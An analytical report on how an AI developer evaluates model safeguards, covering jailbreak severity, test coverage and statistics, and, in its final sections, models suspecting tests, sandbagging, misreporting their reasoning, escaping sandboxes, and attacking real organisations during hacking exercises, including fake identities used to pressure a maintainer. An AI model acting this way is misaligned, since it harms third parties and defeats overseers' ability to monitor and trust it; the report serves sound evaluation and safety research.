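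Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It promised to share information about significant jailbreaks quickly too.

Nearly all of these details come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in presenting the bypass as minor. Its test of other models is still the right kind of evidence, because anyone with Amazon's report can repeat it. The government may also have had concerns that it didn't explain. *Who pulls the plug*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration that had been going on for months. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the defence secretary had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge found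 that the government's measures in the dispute appeared designed to punish Anthropic. That history is a reason to be cautious about the government's motives in June, but it doesn't show what they were.

The case is weak evidence on whether automated attackers find what skilled people find, because Anthropic doesn't say whether Amazon's researchers worked by hand or with an automated attacker. It does show that outsiders can quickly find something that the developer's pre-release tests missed or treated as unimportant.

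### How serious is a jailbreak?

The parties to the Fable 5 dispute had no common way to describe how serious Amazon's finding was. An attack success rate doesn't help, because it counts a trivial success the same as a disastrous one. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on four scales: capability gain and breadth, which describe what an attacker gets, and ease of weaponisation and discoverability, which describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm.

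Anthropic hasn't published scores for either of the cases below, so the last two columns are only what its descriptions suggest.

| Axis | What raises the score | Amazon's finding, Fable 5 | Trajectory's four exploits, Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes the attacker far beyond what existing tools can do | Low, since weaker models could do the same | Probably low, though Anthropic reports no test of the weaker models alone |
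| Breadth | One technique works on many different offensive tasks | Apparently narrow | Low, since each approach suited only its own task |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes little human effort to turn into an attack | Unclear | Low, since it took a lot of manual work and a second model |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique | Unclear, though the government knew of it within three days of release | Unclear |

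Anthropic looked mainly at capability gain, so it regarded Amazon's finding as minor. But a government official might reasonably have been more concerned that somebody had got past the safeguards of a very capable model so soon after its release. Even if this bypass gave access to nothing dangerous, it raised the chance that other bypasses would, which was a reason to trust the safeguards less.

The people at risk may also disagree with the developer about how much breadth matters. A jailbreak that produces an exploit for only one program will score low on breadth because it gives an attacker few options, but it could be the most serious jailbreak for a hospital that relies on that program.

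The rating also depends on what help the developer permits. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it allowed all users to search for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs, where it considers the search more useful to attackers. If the flaws in Amazon's report were in source code, finding them would no longer have required a jailbreak less than three months later.

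Combining the four scores into one verdict also requires judgement. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is easy to discover, easy to turn into an attack and universal, on a model that gives the attacker a large gain. A technique that gives an expert team a large gain on a single important target would not fit that description, however much damage it did. Anthropic could therefore say it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Fable 5.1, even though Trajectory Labs had obtained four working exploits with the model's help.

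## How much of the range of harms is tested?

The three outside organisations that attacked Claude Fable 5.1 before its release all worked on cybersecurity. Developers test other harms much less evenly. For some, they measure what a non-refusing version can do, send the finished model single requests, and hold whole conversations with it. For others, they do only one or two of these, or have experts read transcripts without publishing a score.

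### Coverage by domain

The table shows how Anthropic tested the network that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share. The single-turn tests, each one request and one answer, cover 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic doesn't list all 16 next to the results, so some entries in the table are marked "probably".

| Domain | Capability test | Single-turn test | Multi-turn test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Mostly on a helpful-only variant | Probably in the overall score | Scored for biological weapons |
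| Cybersecurity | In a safeguards-off configuration | Malicious coding requests, scored separately | Scored, with an automated attacker |
| Influence operations | On a helpful-only variant | Probably in the overall score | Scored |
| Violent extremism | None reported | Probably in the overall score | Scored |
| Tracking and surveillance | None reported | Probably in the overall score | Scored |
| Child safety | None reported | Scored separately | Scored |
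| Suicide and self-harm | None reported | Scored separately | Scored |
| Disordered eating | None reported | Scored separately | Expert review only |
| Illegal substances | None reported | In the overall score | No result discussed |

Self-harm and disordered eating hardly need a capability test, but it is less clear why surveillance has none. Identifying the person behind an anonymous account, or profiling thousands of dissidents at once, takes skill and a lot of labour, and a model might be far better at these tasks than the people who would misuse it. Anthropic could test this by having a helpful-only variant attempt them with invented people and records.

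Cybersecurity gets the most thorough testing. Anthropic had people and machines attack the safeguards. It also checked whether Fable 5.1's classifiers flag examples of harmful requests, and the classifiers got the maximum score. It used samples of real traffic to measure how often they block defensive work. For child safety and self-harm, the only reviewers Anthropic mentions are its own policy experts.

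Those experts read transcripts in every domain, but their reading is the only test of conversations about disordered eating. They found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to volunteer figures such as a daily calorie need to users who described bingeing or purging. These users might treat such a figure as a target. With users who described restricting their food, it still tended to calculate such numbers, mostly to persuade them to eat more. An automatic grader would probably miss that distinction unless its rubric already included it. But readers can't tell how large the change was, because "less likely" could mean a drop from 50% to 40% or from 5% to 1%.

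### What an overall score can hide

Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% on single harmful requests without a system prompt. This score is an average over the 16 areas and seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian), and the model could do much worse than average on some of the 112 combinations. For example, if each language supplies the same number of requests, the model could have an overall failure rate of 5.33% by failing 5.33% of the time in every language, or by failing 4% of the time in six languages and 13.3% in the seventh.

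The same dilution affects the policy areas. Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes most of the gap to illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. If the 16 areas count equally, an area responsible for more than half of the gap must itself be much further behind:

gap in that area > ½ × 1.67 × 16 ≈ 13 points

So a difference that looks small overall probably means that Fable 5.1 did considerably worse than Opus 5 on drugs.

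How bad this is depends on what counts as a failure. In one case, the model declined to name a dose for an injection but explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly to catch a wider variety of possible failures, and many of the answers it marked as failures actively discouraged drug use. A drugs charity might consider the injection advice good harm reduction, but it could also help someone who had never injected before to start.

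### From one message to a conversation

Anthropic reports both single-turn and multi-turn scores for self-harm and child safety. It measured them on the API (the interface other companies use to build on the model) with no system prompt, and again on claude.ai, its consumer chat service.

| Domain and setting | Harmless answers to single requests | Conversations handled appropriately throughout |
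|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, API | 99.30% | 60% (±14) |
| Suicide and self-harm, claude.ai | 100% | 94% (±7) |
| Child safety, API | 99.90% | 84% (±6) |
| Child safety, claude.ai | 99.98% | 100% |

The API figures for whole conversations make it hard to describe both domains as nearly solved, even though a single bad reply fails a conversation. A developer that published only the single-turn column could make that claim.

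The transcripts suggest what kinds of failure longer conversations reveal. In conversations about self-harm, the model sometimes agreed that hurting oneself can regulate difficult emotions or bring relief, or validated a user's fear of seeking help. One-line requests seldom test for these responses because they give users little room to describe such feelings. On child safety, the model reliably refused openly abusive requests, but when users claimed an academic or protective purpose, it sometimes accepted the claim and described grooming tactics in practical detail.

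Anthropic argues that the answer would give an abuser no meaningful help, because this detail is already available in literature written to protect children. That is a reasonable point about how much harm the answer could do, but it is less reassuring about the model's judgement. The same willingness to accept a stated purpose could do more harm on subjects where the details aren't public.

Reviewers saw this in other domains too. Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing why the user wanted help, and it was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user called this an academic or historical exercise. It usually still declined the most dangerous steps. In one influence-operations test, it helped with ordinary messaging for a social media campaign but refused to write the coordinated posting schedule or the invented account histories that would have made the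 accounts look independent.

### Why the scores don't rank the harms

Anthropic grades each domain against a different rubric, so it warns against reading the 60% and 84% figures as evidence that Fable 5.1 handles self-harm worse than child safety.

Suppose a model makes a tactless remark in 39% of conversations and gives dangerous information in another 1%. The same behaviour would score 60% under a rubric that fails a conversation for either, and 99% under one that fails it only for dangerous information.

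The 40% failure rate on self-harm may include failures of very different severity. Anthropic says the remarks that validated self-harm always came in answers that also discouraged it and directed the user to human support. It still considers the remarks undesirable, and a person in crisis might remember the validation and ignore the rest. But such an answer is less severe than one that explains a method of suicide. If Anthropic reported failures by severity, readers could tell how many of the 40% were of each kind.

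Suites differ in their scenarios as well as their rubrics. A model will score lower on a suite whose imaginary users are more persistent or more plausible, even under the same rubric. Readers can compare models within one suite if the scores come from the same system card. Anthropic routinely updates its evaluations, so an older model's score can change from one card to the next even though the model hasn't changed.

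### What ±14 points implies

Anthropic doesn't give the number of self-harm conversations next to the result, but the margin of error allows an estimate. If ±14 points is a 95% confidence interval and the conversations are independent,

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share of appropriate conversations and *n* is their number. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 1.96² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.14² ≈ 47

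The claude.ai figure, 94% with a margin of 7 points, gives about 44. Since both percentages are rounded, 50 conversations would fit well, with 30 handled appropriately on the API and 47 on claude.ai. The child safety result implies a larger test, with roughly 140 conversations. (If the margins were single standard errors, the self-harm test would have had only about 12 conversations, but developers normally report 95% intervals.)

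With about 50 conversations, the true rate on similar ones could be from 46% to 74%. That range is narrow enough to establish a serious weakness but too wide to tell which of two models is better. Mythos 5 scored 54% on the same test, also with a margin of 14 points, so Fable 5.1's apparent improvement of 6 points has a margin of about 20. Anthropic would need about 1,060 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 6-point difference.

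Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of one network, so they should behave alike without the outer safeguards. On the API, they scored 58% and 54% on self-harm, and 88% and 89% on child safety. These differences presumably come from chance, so they give an idea of how much a score can vary when the model stays the same.

The margins of error may also be too narrow. Anthropic's 160 influence-operations conversations come from only 16 scenarios, and conversations from the same scenario will tend to turn out alike. If the correlation within a scenario is only 0.1, the 160 give as much information as about 84 independent conversations, and the margin around a score of 50% grows from 8 points to 11. If every conversation from a scenario ends the same way, they give as much information as 16, and the margin is about 25 points. In that case, generating more conversations from the same scenarios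 would help little, and Anthropic would have to write more scenarios, which takes experts' time.

### What the system prompt changes

The self-harm failure rate fell from 40% on the API to 6% on claude.ai, and the child safety failure rate fell from 16% to zero. (If the claude.ai test also had about 140 child safety conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%.) Few other safeguards can reduce failures this much with so little work, since a system prompt is only text that a developer can change without retraining the model.

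The self-harm score on claude.ai may make the prompt look slightly more effective than it is. Before the release, Anthropic added instructions that steer the model away from describing self-harm as effective, which its reviewers had seen it do. It says the change partly fixed the problem. If Anthropic measured the result on the same scenarios that had revealed the weakness, the score would overstate how well the instructions work in unfamiliar conversations. Testing on new scenarios would settle this.

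Across all 16 areas, the prompt raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response by 4.86 points, to 99.53%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects from 0% to 0.34%. If 1% of requests on these subjects were harmful, for example, the prompt would prevent about five harmful answers in every 10,000 requests and refuse about 34 harmless requests. That seems a good trade if the harmful answers are about weapons, but a poorer one if they are mild drug advice.

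The system prompt protects users only in products that include it. Companies that build on the API write their own system prompt or use none, though Anthropic encourages them to add comparable instructions. Some of Anthropic's other production safeguards still apply to these companies, so the model scores lower on the bare API than it would in the products most users encounter. But a customer's prompt could also make the model's behavior worse. For example, a companion app might tell the model to stay in character and always be supportive, which could encourage the validation that Anthropic's reviewers disliked.

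This matters most for children. The perfect child safety score comes from Claude.ai, which is only for adults. Children may use products that other companies build on the API, but those companies must follow extra rules, and Anthropic doesn't write their prompts. Testing the model under a range of typical customer prompts, including badly written ones, would give more information about those products than either published score does.

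### Which domains got better or worse

The next table compares the failure rates of Mythos 5, from June 2026, and Mythos 5.1, from September. Both ran on the API without a system prompt. The last column combines the two published margins of error.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Is the change larger than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All single harmful requests | 2.91% | 5.33% | Yes |
| Disordered eating, single requests | 2.12% | 4.31% | Yes |
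| Self-harm, single requests | 0.33% | 0.70% | No |
| Child safety, single requests | 0% | 0.10% | No |
| Self-harm, conversations | 46% | 40% | No |
| Child safety, conversations | 11% | 16% | No |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed twice as often as Fable 5 on disordered eating. The difference is well outside the margin of error, so Anthropic's description of the two models as comparable is generous. On claude.ai the difference nearly disappears. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.43% of risky requests about disordered eating, compared with 99.64% for Fable 5, and the two models' scores across all areas are almost identical.

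In conversations, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 worse than Mythos 5 on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism, but the experts saw improvements that the scores don't capture. When self-harm came up, Mythos 5.1 more often asked directly whether the user was having suicidal thoughts. It was less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm such as holding ice cubes, which clinicians disagree about, and it no longer promised that calling a crisis line would never lead to contact with emergency services.

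Some weaknesses have persisted across releases. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5's conversations were broadly similar to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but that its answers were longer and more detailed than is desirable in some harm-reduction contexts. The injection advice from Fable 5.1 looks like the same problem. Opus 5 did improve on election integrity, giving fewer failed and borderline answers than Opus 4.8 in a new multi-turn test suite.

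The decline seems to have continued in November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. thezvi sees "noticeable slippage" on some harmlessness measures in their system card and finds it odd that Anthropic allowed it. He isn't worried, because most of the rates are still very high, and he suspects that when the model and the rubric disagree, the model is often right.

He may be right about some of the drug and self-harm answers, where reasonable professionals disagree about what a good answer is. But a developer can't assume so, because a model that is becoming less careful would also fail the rubric more often. To check, the developer could give outside clinicians or drug workers a sample of failed answers mixed with ones that passed, and ask them to judge each without knowing its grade. The rubric would need changing if they approved of most of the failed answers, and the model would need changing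 if they rejected them.

Fable 5.2's classifiers offer no obvious protection against this kind of decline. Help Net Security reports that they block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, so a conversation about self-harm or dieting wouldn't normally trigger them. On those topics, users depend much more on the model's own judgement and the system prompt, so there are fewer other safeguards if the underlying model gets worse.

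### Comparing one developer with another

OpenAI also uses multi-turn tests, but its results don't translate into Anthropic's. OpenAI counts a model as successful only if it withstands every attempt, while Anthropic reports the share of single conversations that went well. Suppose a model handles 90% of conversations acceptably. Anthropic's method would give it 90%. A method that requires ten independent conversations in a row without a failure would give it

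0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

The model would be equally safe in both reports. To convert one figure into the other, a reader would have to know the number of attempts and assume that they are independent, but an adaptive attacker's attempts are not. Even after the conversion, the reports would still differ in their attackers, scenarios and rubrics.

Developers also choose different domains for capability tests. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its capability thresholds. Anthropic has since built its test of whole influence campaigns and made the result part of its release decisions. A reader who looked only at each company's published tests could easily mistake a difference in policy for a difference between the models.

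A fair comparison would need an outside body to run the same conversations against each company's product, with the same grader and the normal safeguards on. It would not cover what the models can do when they don't refuse, because outsiders rarely get helpful-only variants from several companies at once. But for self-harm, child safety and disordered eating, the product's behaviour is what matters, and anyone with an ordinary account could measure it.

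### What puts a harm on the list

Anthropic bases its tests of harmful requests mainly on its usage policy, which lists what customers may not do, and its weapons tests on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks. It also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets its obligations under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

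The EU Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, its signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, including those to public health and fundamental rights.

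California's law, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It covers catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish how they assess these risks, and must summarise the results when they release a new model.

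The three misuse domains where Anthropic runs capability tests closely match the Code's list, and Anthropic uses the Code's phrase "harmful manipulation" for the threshold behind its influence-campaign test. Anthropic was testing for weapons and hacking before either set of rules existed, so the rules can't be the only reason for the match, though they do make those tests harder to drop.

Self-harm and disordered eating have no such support in these two texts. California's definition counts deaths in a single incident, but a chatbot that handles suicidal users badly would hurt people in separate conversations, so even a large total over a year might not include an incident that meets the definition. The Code's wider duty to consider public health could cover such harms, but it leaves much more to the developer's judgement than the four named risks do. Neither text sets a minimum number of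 conversations, scenarios or languages.

The Code asks signatories to give independent evaluators access, after release, to a version of the model with the fewest safety measures for the risk in question, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. That would let outsiders check a developer's capability results in the four named domains. It would help little in domains where the only question is how the ordinary model behaves.

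### Where the tests are thinnest

Language coverage is an obvious gap. Anthropic lists seven languages for its single-turn tests but none for its conversations. In its results, the model does worst in long conversations, which is a reason to test those in several languages too. A user may also switch languages halfway through, or write in slang that the model understands less well than the formal language.

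Measuring the appropriate response rate to within 5 points for each combination of the 16 areas and seven languages would take roughly 41,000 conversations, or about 370 per combination if the rate is 60%. A simulated user can hold that many fairly cheaply. It is more expensive to find policy experts who know how people talk about suicide or extremism in Hindi or Korean, and who can check whether the grader interpreted the answers correctly. A developer could start with the languages where single-turn failures are most common, if it had separate failure rates for each language.

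Images get less attention than text. Claude accepts images but produces only text, and the one finding about images in the mental health results comes from expert review. When users shared pictures of their bodies, Mythos 5.1 was more willing than Mythos 5 to comment on their health based on their shape or size. The system prompt on claude.ai reduced this, but Anthropic gives no rates with or without it. If a voice system turns speech into text before the model reads it, the sound of the speaker crying is lost, and tests that use only written messages can't measure the effect of that loss.

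Conversations also differ in length, and nobody can safely extrapolate from short tests to long ones. A longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail, but the risk per message may change along the way. Suppose a model gets through 60% of ten-message conversations without a bad reply. If the risk per message stayed constant, it would get through only about 8% of 50-message conversations (0.6⁵). But the risk might fall once the model recognised the danger, as seemed to happen in Owiredu-Ashley's small study, where most successful attacks came in the first message. Or it might rise as the model gradually relaxed its limits, which Anthropic's reviewers sometimes saw. None of these tests comes close to covering someone who confides in a chatbot every evening for months, and such users are among the people for whom a bad reply could matter most.

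Tests of single conversations also miss harmful tasks split among several accounts, much as Trajectory Labs' testers split their exploits among separate requests. In the influence-operations example, a campaign organiser could get the messages from one account, ask another for a calendar of "product announcements", and write the account histories with a different company's model. Each conversation might pass its rubric. To test whether its monitoring would detect this, a developer would have to split one operation among a group of fake accounts, hide them among ordinary users, and count how many the monitoring links together.

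## What goes wrong inside the test

Even a test with many scenarios gives misleading results if the model behaves differently in it than it would with real users. A model that detects signs of a test may be more careful than usual. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2026, some models also attacked real people and organisations during tests of their hacking ability.

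### When a model suspects a test

The simplest way to measure how often a model suspects it is being tested is to read the reasoning it writes before answering and count how often it raises the possibility. This count is a minimum, because a model can react to signs of a test without writing about them. Researchers can also show a model a mix of test and real conversations and ask which are which. That measures whether the model can tell them apart, but not whether it does so unprompted. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, studied both questions at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), using models that played a research assistant inside an AI company. Other researchers look inside the network for activity that occurs when a model recognizes a test.

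Suspicion can make a misuse result look better than the model's behaviour in use. Suppose a model mishandles a share *u* of harmful requests when it suspects nothing and a smaller share *a* when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share *g* of conversations, then

measured failure rate = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *u*

With *u* at 10% and *a* at 2%, a model that suspects a test 20% of the time will have a measured failure rate of 8.4%. An otherwise identical successor that suspects a test 70% of the time will have a measured rate of 4.4%. The measured rate would nearly halve, but the rate for real users would stay near 10% because their conversations seldom look like tests.

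A developer could compare the conversations where the model wrote that it suspected a test with the rest, but the difference will look too small because the rest will include some where it was suspicious and didn't write so. The requests that look most like a test may also be the most blatant ones, which the model would have refused anyway. Suspicion can also make a model more likely to help with something harmful, on the grounds that nothing in the test is real.

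In 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognized that it was being tested. The tests used three families of scenarios, which gave the model openings to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame somebody for financial crimes. In the system card passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic explains that the model clearly voiced its awareness of the test in all three families. Since each family consisted of similar variants, Anthropic expected that the model was aware in the other conversations too.

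The problem has grown since then. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it recognised a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and wrote in the Mythos 5 system card that models don't always say so when they recognise one. In November 2026, according to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security gives no rate to use in the formula above. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes the models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, outside testing, study of the models' internal activity and reviews of internal transcripts. If those transcripts come from employees' ordinary work, they are useful because there is no test to recognise, but employees presumably make few serious attempts at misuse.

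### Holding back on purpose

Sandbagging would undermine a capability test because a low score would no longer mean low ability. Khursheed and colleagues, who studied the side effects of making helpful-only variants, also checked for sandbagging using an arithmetic test that Meinke and colleagues designed in 2024. The model gets simple sums and a documentation file. It reads in the file that a high score will lead to retraining, which would interfere with a goal given in its system prompt. The model is sandbagging if it gets sums wrong that it can do when nothing depends on the score. Arithmetic suits this purpose because testers already know how well the model can do it, whereas nobody knows in advance what the right score is on a dangerous biology task.

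The helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 held back much more often than the ordinary version. Its written reasoning put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy, as might be expected from a model trained to do whatever it is told. The ordinary version often recognised the set-up as an evaluation and rejected it. Its better result therefore comes partly from recognising the test, and doesn't show what it would do if it took the threat of retraining seriously.

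This result has limited bearing on weapons tests, where testers don't normally give the model a goal that conflicts with scoring well. Most of the other helpful-only models that Khursheed and colleagues examined held back about as often as their ordinary counterparts, or less often. Their own variants trained on invented documents are a bit more worrying because they occasionally held back even without being given a goal. In their reasoning, these variants wrote about a made-up goal, such as getting deployed or avoiding the removal of their knowledge. So character training can make a variant's capability scores less trustworthy, at least in small models.

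Developers look for sandbagging mainly by reading transcripts. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic graded 1,000 transcripts from model snapshots, including a helpful-only one. But even if a perfect grader found no sandbagging in 1,000 independent transcripts, it could still occur in up to 0.3% of similar ones, by the rule of three. More importantly, a deliberately vague answer can look exactly like an honest failure. A grader can identify it only if the model writes down its intention or fails at something it has done before.

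A model's account of its own work is unreliable. In its sabotage tests, UK AISI gave models a history in which they had already reasoned about sabotaging a task. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning did not match what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A reviewer who saw only the finished work and the summary would probably have missed many of these cases. Reading the private reasoning helps, as long as the model keeps writing its reasons there.

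A developer can also use training to check for ability the test missed, without relying on reading the model's output. If the developer rewards the model for succeeding at the task, as OpenAI did in its gpt-oss study, and the score jumps after very little training, the model probably had the ability all along. This check can fail too, because if the model never succeeds during training, the developer has nothing to reward.

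### Attacks on real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems.

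All three began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the internet open.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour, and used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded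 that the company was not part of the exercise. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had missed the relevant transcripts in its first search. It then searched much more widely, through about 481 million transcripts, and found no other incidents as severe.

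UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate incident in late July. UK AISI ran seven models through a hacking challenge 122 times in total, and in ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

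The two sets of tests differed in several ways:

| | Anthropic's four incidents | UK AISI's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake, while the prompt denied it | Open on purpose |
| External filters | Off | Cybersecurity classifiers off |
| Harmlessness training | In place for the three July cases | Apparently in place |
| How the testers found out | Searching old transcripts | A security alert about outgoing data |

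Anthropic states that the models in its first three cases were not helpful-only versions. UK AISI describes its models as having alignment training and mentions disabling only the classifiers. These were therefore safeguards-off configurations, and neither organisation attributes the attacks to helpful-only training. The incidents weaken one assumption behind that configuration, that a model with its ordinary training would keep to the task without being told to.

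How often such things happen depends heavily on the set-up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) as out of scope, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. UK AISI had also misconfigured some prompts, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that the challenge couldn't be solved by permitted means. This can't be the whole explanation, since in other runs the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution and still broke the rules. An initial scan by METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside METR's own evaluations.

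### Whether the models took the targets for real

Anthropic first explained its incidents as mostly operational failures. It argued that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that claim, conceding that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

Anthropic changed its mind partly because of a method called resampling, in which researchers restart the model from a chosen point in the transcript, change one piece of evidence and see whether it acts differently. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed the internet was simulated, stronger evidence of a real internet should have made it stop. That evidence made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual outputs from the incident to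 separate copies of Mythos 5, without what had come before, and these copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system. Anthropic calls this pattern biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. It had previously assumed that the real company was a permitted target. The internal research model's decision to stop had looked like the encouraging part of the July disclosure. But the model continued its attack in most of the resampled runs, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

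UK AISI investigated its own incident in similar ways. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

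That seems right, and it means treating good and bad results differently. If a model attacks what it calls a simulated person, the label may be a rationalisation that it would also use on a real one. If it behaves well in what it calls a test, the good behaviour may disappear outside. Neither remark improves the result. (There will be some false alarms under this rule, since attacking a simulated network is exactly what a capture-the-flag exercise asks for. The rule makes sense for actions outside the stated limits.)

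Newer models do better in reconstructions of these events. In one Anthropic reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed UK AISI's incident from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. But a reconstruction is a simulation, so a newer model is correct when it writes in its reasoning that it is in one. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from recognising the test.

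A later experiment helps a little. Anthropic put models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, which is a sealed computing environment, and most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security gives the share in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
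| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

If Mythos 5.2 still escaped 39% of the time when it suspected nothing, and never when it suspected a test, it would have to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios to score 3.1%. That is possible, since it voices suspicion more than the other models. But Opus 5.5 scored almost the same while voicing less suspicion, which suggests that training accounts for much of the improvement. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Suspicion that the models didn't voice could still have affected both results.

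### Realism against containment

A test is harder for a model to recognise when it resembles real work, with live services, ordinary software and believable companies. But these features also give a misbehaving model something real to damage. UK AISI left internet access open so that agents could download tools and testers could see what a capable attacker might achieve. It later admitted that it had accepted this risk when models were weaker and had been too slow to reconsider as they improved. Sealing the environment may lead testers to underestimate the model's ability, and may also help the model recognise the test.

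Testers can partly avoid the choice by simulating the outside world. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model in 80 environments with flaws that let it cheat, then put it in hacking scenarios where another language model simulated every response from the computer. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outsiders, while the version from before this training and several public models misbehaved less. A sealed test can therefore reveal a severe tendency to misbehave without endangering anyone, but it is less informative about a model that behaves well.

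Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. By the time of Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), at the end of August, it had resumed them under new rules, which also bind outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Before starting, testers ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, and confirm that the challenge has a solution.
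- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic while it works, and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.

The prompt also has to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network, but a claim can turn out to be false, as it did in July, and give the model a reason to doubt everything else it sees.

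These rules would probably have prevented the July incidents, but they have limits. If the prompt forbids contact with outsiders, the test no longer shows whether a model would leave them alone without that instruction, which many real users won't think to include. The escape rehearsal works only if the model tries its best, so sandbagging would undermine it. Monitors can also fail. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but one that reviewed the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

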